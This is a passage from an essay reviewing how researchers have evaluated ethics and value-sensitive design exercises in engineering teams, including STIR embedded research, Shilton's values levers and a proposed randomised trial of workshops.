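There was too little material to compare the two groups' decisions, but the proposed remedies were very uneven. Many participants wanted to collect more photographs of under-represented people, while one looked for a way to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Four suggested finding a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. None of them had to persuade a client to pay for the replacement, so the study can show at most that participants noticed problems with the dataset.

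### A social scientist in the laboratory

In Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist or humanities scholar spends weeks or months in a laboratory and asks researchers about their decisions as they make them. The questions follow a protocol that brings out the considerations behind each choice, and the scholar can ask follow-up questions, which a document can't do. The approach is also called "midstream modulation" because it is meant to influence the everyday technical decisions made after a project is funded and before anyone uses the result.

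On the scheduling team, such a visitor might talk to an engineer who is deciding how long to keep the agent's log. If she says a year, the visitor asks why, what else she considered and whom the choice affects. The engineer may have a good answer, or may realise she copied the number from another project.

In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) applied the method in two laboratory studies to see whether it could make scientists reflect more critically on their work. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) wrote that university studies had shown this was possible, but that few people had examined whether the method suited industry.

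STIR researchers call the changes they record "modulations". Lange and colleagues define these as changes in practitioners' considerations and actions attributable to the embedded researcher. They report that Schuurbiers, and later Flipse's group in 2014, documented modulations in a range of laboratories, and that a 2018 study observed them even after a much shorter engagement.

The definition of modulation covers changes in what people consider as well as changes in what they do. The scheduling engineer would meet it by mentioning nurses' privacy for the first time or by shortening the storage period to a week, but only the shorter storage period resembles a changed requirement. A total that includes both kinds of modulation can't show how often anyone acted differently.

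It is also difficult to show that an embedded researcher caused a change. Unlike someone who sends out a survey a year later, she can record what an engineer intended before a conversation and what he did after it. If he also says that her question changed his mind, that is fairly good evidence. But he might have made the same change after talking to his supervisor, and nobody can observe the same laboratory without her. He may also overstate her influence because she is sitting next to him.

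### Values levers

Katie Shilton, a similar embedded researcher, studied what else in a laboratory made engineers think about values. The laboratory, at the University of California, Los Angeles, designed phone software that recorded people's locations and habits, and had hired her to help with privacy. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010) draws on two years of observation, usually at least ten hours a week, and on interviews with 27 of the team's roughly 30 members.

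*Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) introduces the term "values levers" for practices that started conversations about values and helped the design team agree to treat those values as design criteria. Many of these practices were ordinary parts of the work.

The team tested its software on colleagues. A graduate student showed them a map of her movements, which revealed that she had been cutting through car parks and petrol stations to avoid traffic. They teased her for weeks. Another time, a colleague noticed from her data that she hadn't left home all weekend. The student later said this experience was partly why she became interested in privacy, and she became the lead developer of the laboratory's privacy software.

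Mixing computer scientists and statisticians on a team also made a difference. The computer scientists were mostly interested in the system that carried the data, while the statisticians kept asking about the data, including whether a week of someone's records meant anything. These questions led to discussions about how to represent, share and protect personal information.

Rules also helped. Students couldn't get phones for a study until they wrote consent forms and considered letting users check and delete their data.

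Potential users sometimes changed designers' minds. The laboratory held discussions with people living with HIV about an app that would ask about sex and drug use. Participants' willingness to answer depended on who would see the answers, why, and whether a password protected them. A researcher who attended left with a much more concrete idea of privacy and was clearly moved.

But testing could also make designers less concerned about tracking. After trials of a cycling app and several campus projects, another designer concluded that "people just don't care" about being tracked. The effect of internal testing could also fade. A staff member who was shocked to see her home and workplace on a map said she had since relaxed about it.

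Shilton also found that the wording of a question mattered. When she asked students who was in charge of the personal data in their projects, they gave confused answers, and one replied, "Might I ask why this is important?" When she asked where the data was stored and who had access, many could answer in detail. Others still did not know, which is also useful to discover. The scheduling team could ask these questions about its own log in five minutes.

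The levers affected the technology. In the laboratory's early systems, a person's data went straight from the phone to the laboratory's servers. The team then began to build the Personal Data Vault, a store that let people collect and examine their own data before deciding what to share. In 2011 the team was still working on a prototype. Most studies don't trace effects this far, but the prototype doesn't show whether the vault protected anyone.

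It isn't clear how much of this would happen in a company. The laboratory's director already cared about privacy and saw it as an interesting research problem, and work on the vault led to several conference papers. Students could therefore advance their careers by working on privacy, whereas an engineer at the scheduling company who did so might only fall behind on other tasks. Shilton acknowledges that the mix of people and circumstances would be hard to replicate. *Finding Values Levers* (Shilton, 2013) also draws on a second observation project, so the idea is no longer based on one laboratory alone.

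### How far each study got

The table shows the furthest outcome that researchers measured in these studies and in the main tests of other exercises.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Furthest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues, code of ethics | Choices in imaginary situations | None of the five, only intentions |
| Boyd, datasheets | Ethical issues that engineers raised | Noticing |
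| Wang and colleagues, Farsight | Harms that people listed | Noticing |
| Nahar and colleagues, stories about failures | Harms that practitioners listed | Noticing |
| Bednar and Spiekermann, ethical theories | Values that students listed, and whether they would invest | Noticing |
| Govers and colleagues, AI help in workshops | Ideas that teams produced | Discussion |
| Shen and colleagues, Value Cards | Which model student teams recommended | Discussion |
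| STIR studies | What scientists considered and did | A changed research decision, similar to a changed requirement |
| Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues, concept toolkit | Revised ideas for imaginary products | A changed requirement, but for no real product |
| Lange and colleagues, Google workshops | Objectives in planning documents, and later attention to them | A changed requirement |
| Shilton, values levers | Conversations, and work on the vault | A changed requirement and an unfinished prototype |
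| Miller and colleagues, CodeCOOP | The design and launch of a real system | A shipped product |
| Zhu and colleagues, Wikipedia recommendations | Invitations, and newcomers' later activity | A shipped product, with some evidence about the people affected |

The studies that compared people with and without an aid measured only what they intended, noticed or discussed. The studies that produced a working product had no similar team designing the same product without the method. CodeCOOP's successful launch, for instance, can be compared only with the launch of a different company system. Zhu and colleagues found that experienced newcomers became more active after an invitation. This is evidence that the recommendations worked, but a team that had never asked Wikipedia's editors about their values might have built software that worked just as well.

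Recent experiments haven't shown whether these exercises change what gets built. Nahar and colleagues counted harms in 2025, and Govers and colleagues counted ideas in 2026. The designers who tried the concept toolkit revised products that nobody planned to build. The review by Deng and colleagues showed that controlled experiments are rare in research on practitioners.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

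Almost every study of real teams, including the Google workshops, relies on volunteers. This is a problem because a team's enthusiasm might explain both why it asked for a workshop and why it paid attention to ethics afterwards. Shilton's laboratory had likewise chosen to hire someone to work on privacy.

Researchers also rely heavily on what people tell them. Before their experiment, McNamara and colleagues held trial interviews with software engineering researchers, who either couldn't recall ethical decisions from their own work or seemed uncomfortable discussing them, so the team switched to imaginary situations. People who have just spent a day at a workshop may also be reluctant to say it wasn't useful. Requirements documents and released software are better evidence, because people produce them for reasons other than the research and outsiders can check them.

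Many evaluators designed or ran the method they were testing. This can affect the results even when they are honest, because they decide which changes count as successes and usually know which ones they hope to see. Shilton proposes four signs of a successful intervention: the advocate becomes a full member of the team, the conversation changes, designers begin to see values as useful, and the technology changes. Joining the team probably makes an advocate more effective, but it also makes judging the team's work from the outside harder for her.

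Short studies can overstate or understate an exercise's effect. Boyd's participants worked for less than half an hour, and an engineer who raises a concern in that time may forget it by the following week. The student whose colleagues teased her about her driving started working on privacy only later, so a study that ended the day she showed her map would have recorded her embarrassment but missed that work.

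The lack of a comparison group is the most serious weakness, because products often change for other reasons. If the scheduling company adds quiet hours after a workshop, it may have done so because a hospital complained, a competitor offered them or a nurses' union threatened to strike. Even the engineers may not know which of these mattered.

Researchers also can't treat participation as evidence that an exercise changed a product. Vlasceanu and colleagues argue that responsible AI has become "performance rather than practice", with tools that signal responsibility without providing it. If they are right, a company could hold more workshops every year without changing its products.

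### A trial that could answer the question

A trial would have to compare what similar teams build with and without a value exercise. Suppose several software companies enter every team that is about to start a new AI product or major feature, 160 in all, so the trial isn't limited to enthusiasts. A lottery assigns 80 teams to a one-day value exercise and the other 80 to a one-day technical design review. Both groups lose a day's work and get attention from outside experts, so neither could explain a difference in what they build.

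A second lottery gives half the teams in each group two weeks of reserved engineering time and a manager who must reply in writing to every concern. This would help show whether teams struggle to identify the affected values or lack the power to act on them. If the exercise works only for teams with this support, noticing values isn't enough. If the support helps just as much without the exercise, most teams probably already knew what was wrong.

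Before the lottery, an independent panel examines each product plan and talks to some of the people the product would affect. The panel lists up to ten concerns for each product and keeps the list secret. For the scheduling agent, these might include reply times, private reasons for time off and the loss of agency work. Six and twelve months later, assessors who don't know which teams did the exercise read the requirements and test the released product. They count how many concerns the team has dealt with, including by dropping a harmful feature, and look for good changes that the panel didn't think of.

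The researchers publish their measures in advance, and people with no stake in the exercise analyse the results. Every team stays in its original group for the analysis, even if it cancels the exercise because of a deadline. Removing such teams would leave the ones with more time or interest.

Suppose that 20% of ordinary teams would fix a particular kind of problem and that the exercise raises this to 40%. With 160 teams, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Half of those teams would do the exercise, which would take about as many workshops as Google's facilitators ran between 2019 and 2025. Counting several concerns per team should make the trial more sensitive, but detecting a small effect would still require more teams. Engineers might also move between teams or tell colleagues on other teams about the exercise. The researchers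 could address this by assigning whole departments instead of single teams, but they would then need more teams.

This trial would measure effects on the shipped product. Testing whether people fare better would be easier with a separate trial of each important change. With the hospitals' agreement, the scheduling company could turn on quiet hours in 20 randomly chosen wards and leave them off in 20 others for three months. Researchers could then compare how well the nurses rest on their days off and how often shifts are short of staff. If quiet hours help, an exercise that leads teams to add them has probably done some good.

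Few organisations could pay for all this, but a company with one popular workshop could run a much cheaper version. When more teams apply than the facilitators can serve, the company could draw lots to decide which go first, then have an outsider compare the two groups' requirements after six months. The result would apply only to teams that volunteer, and the second group would have to wait those six months for its workshop.
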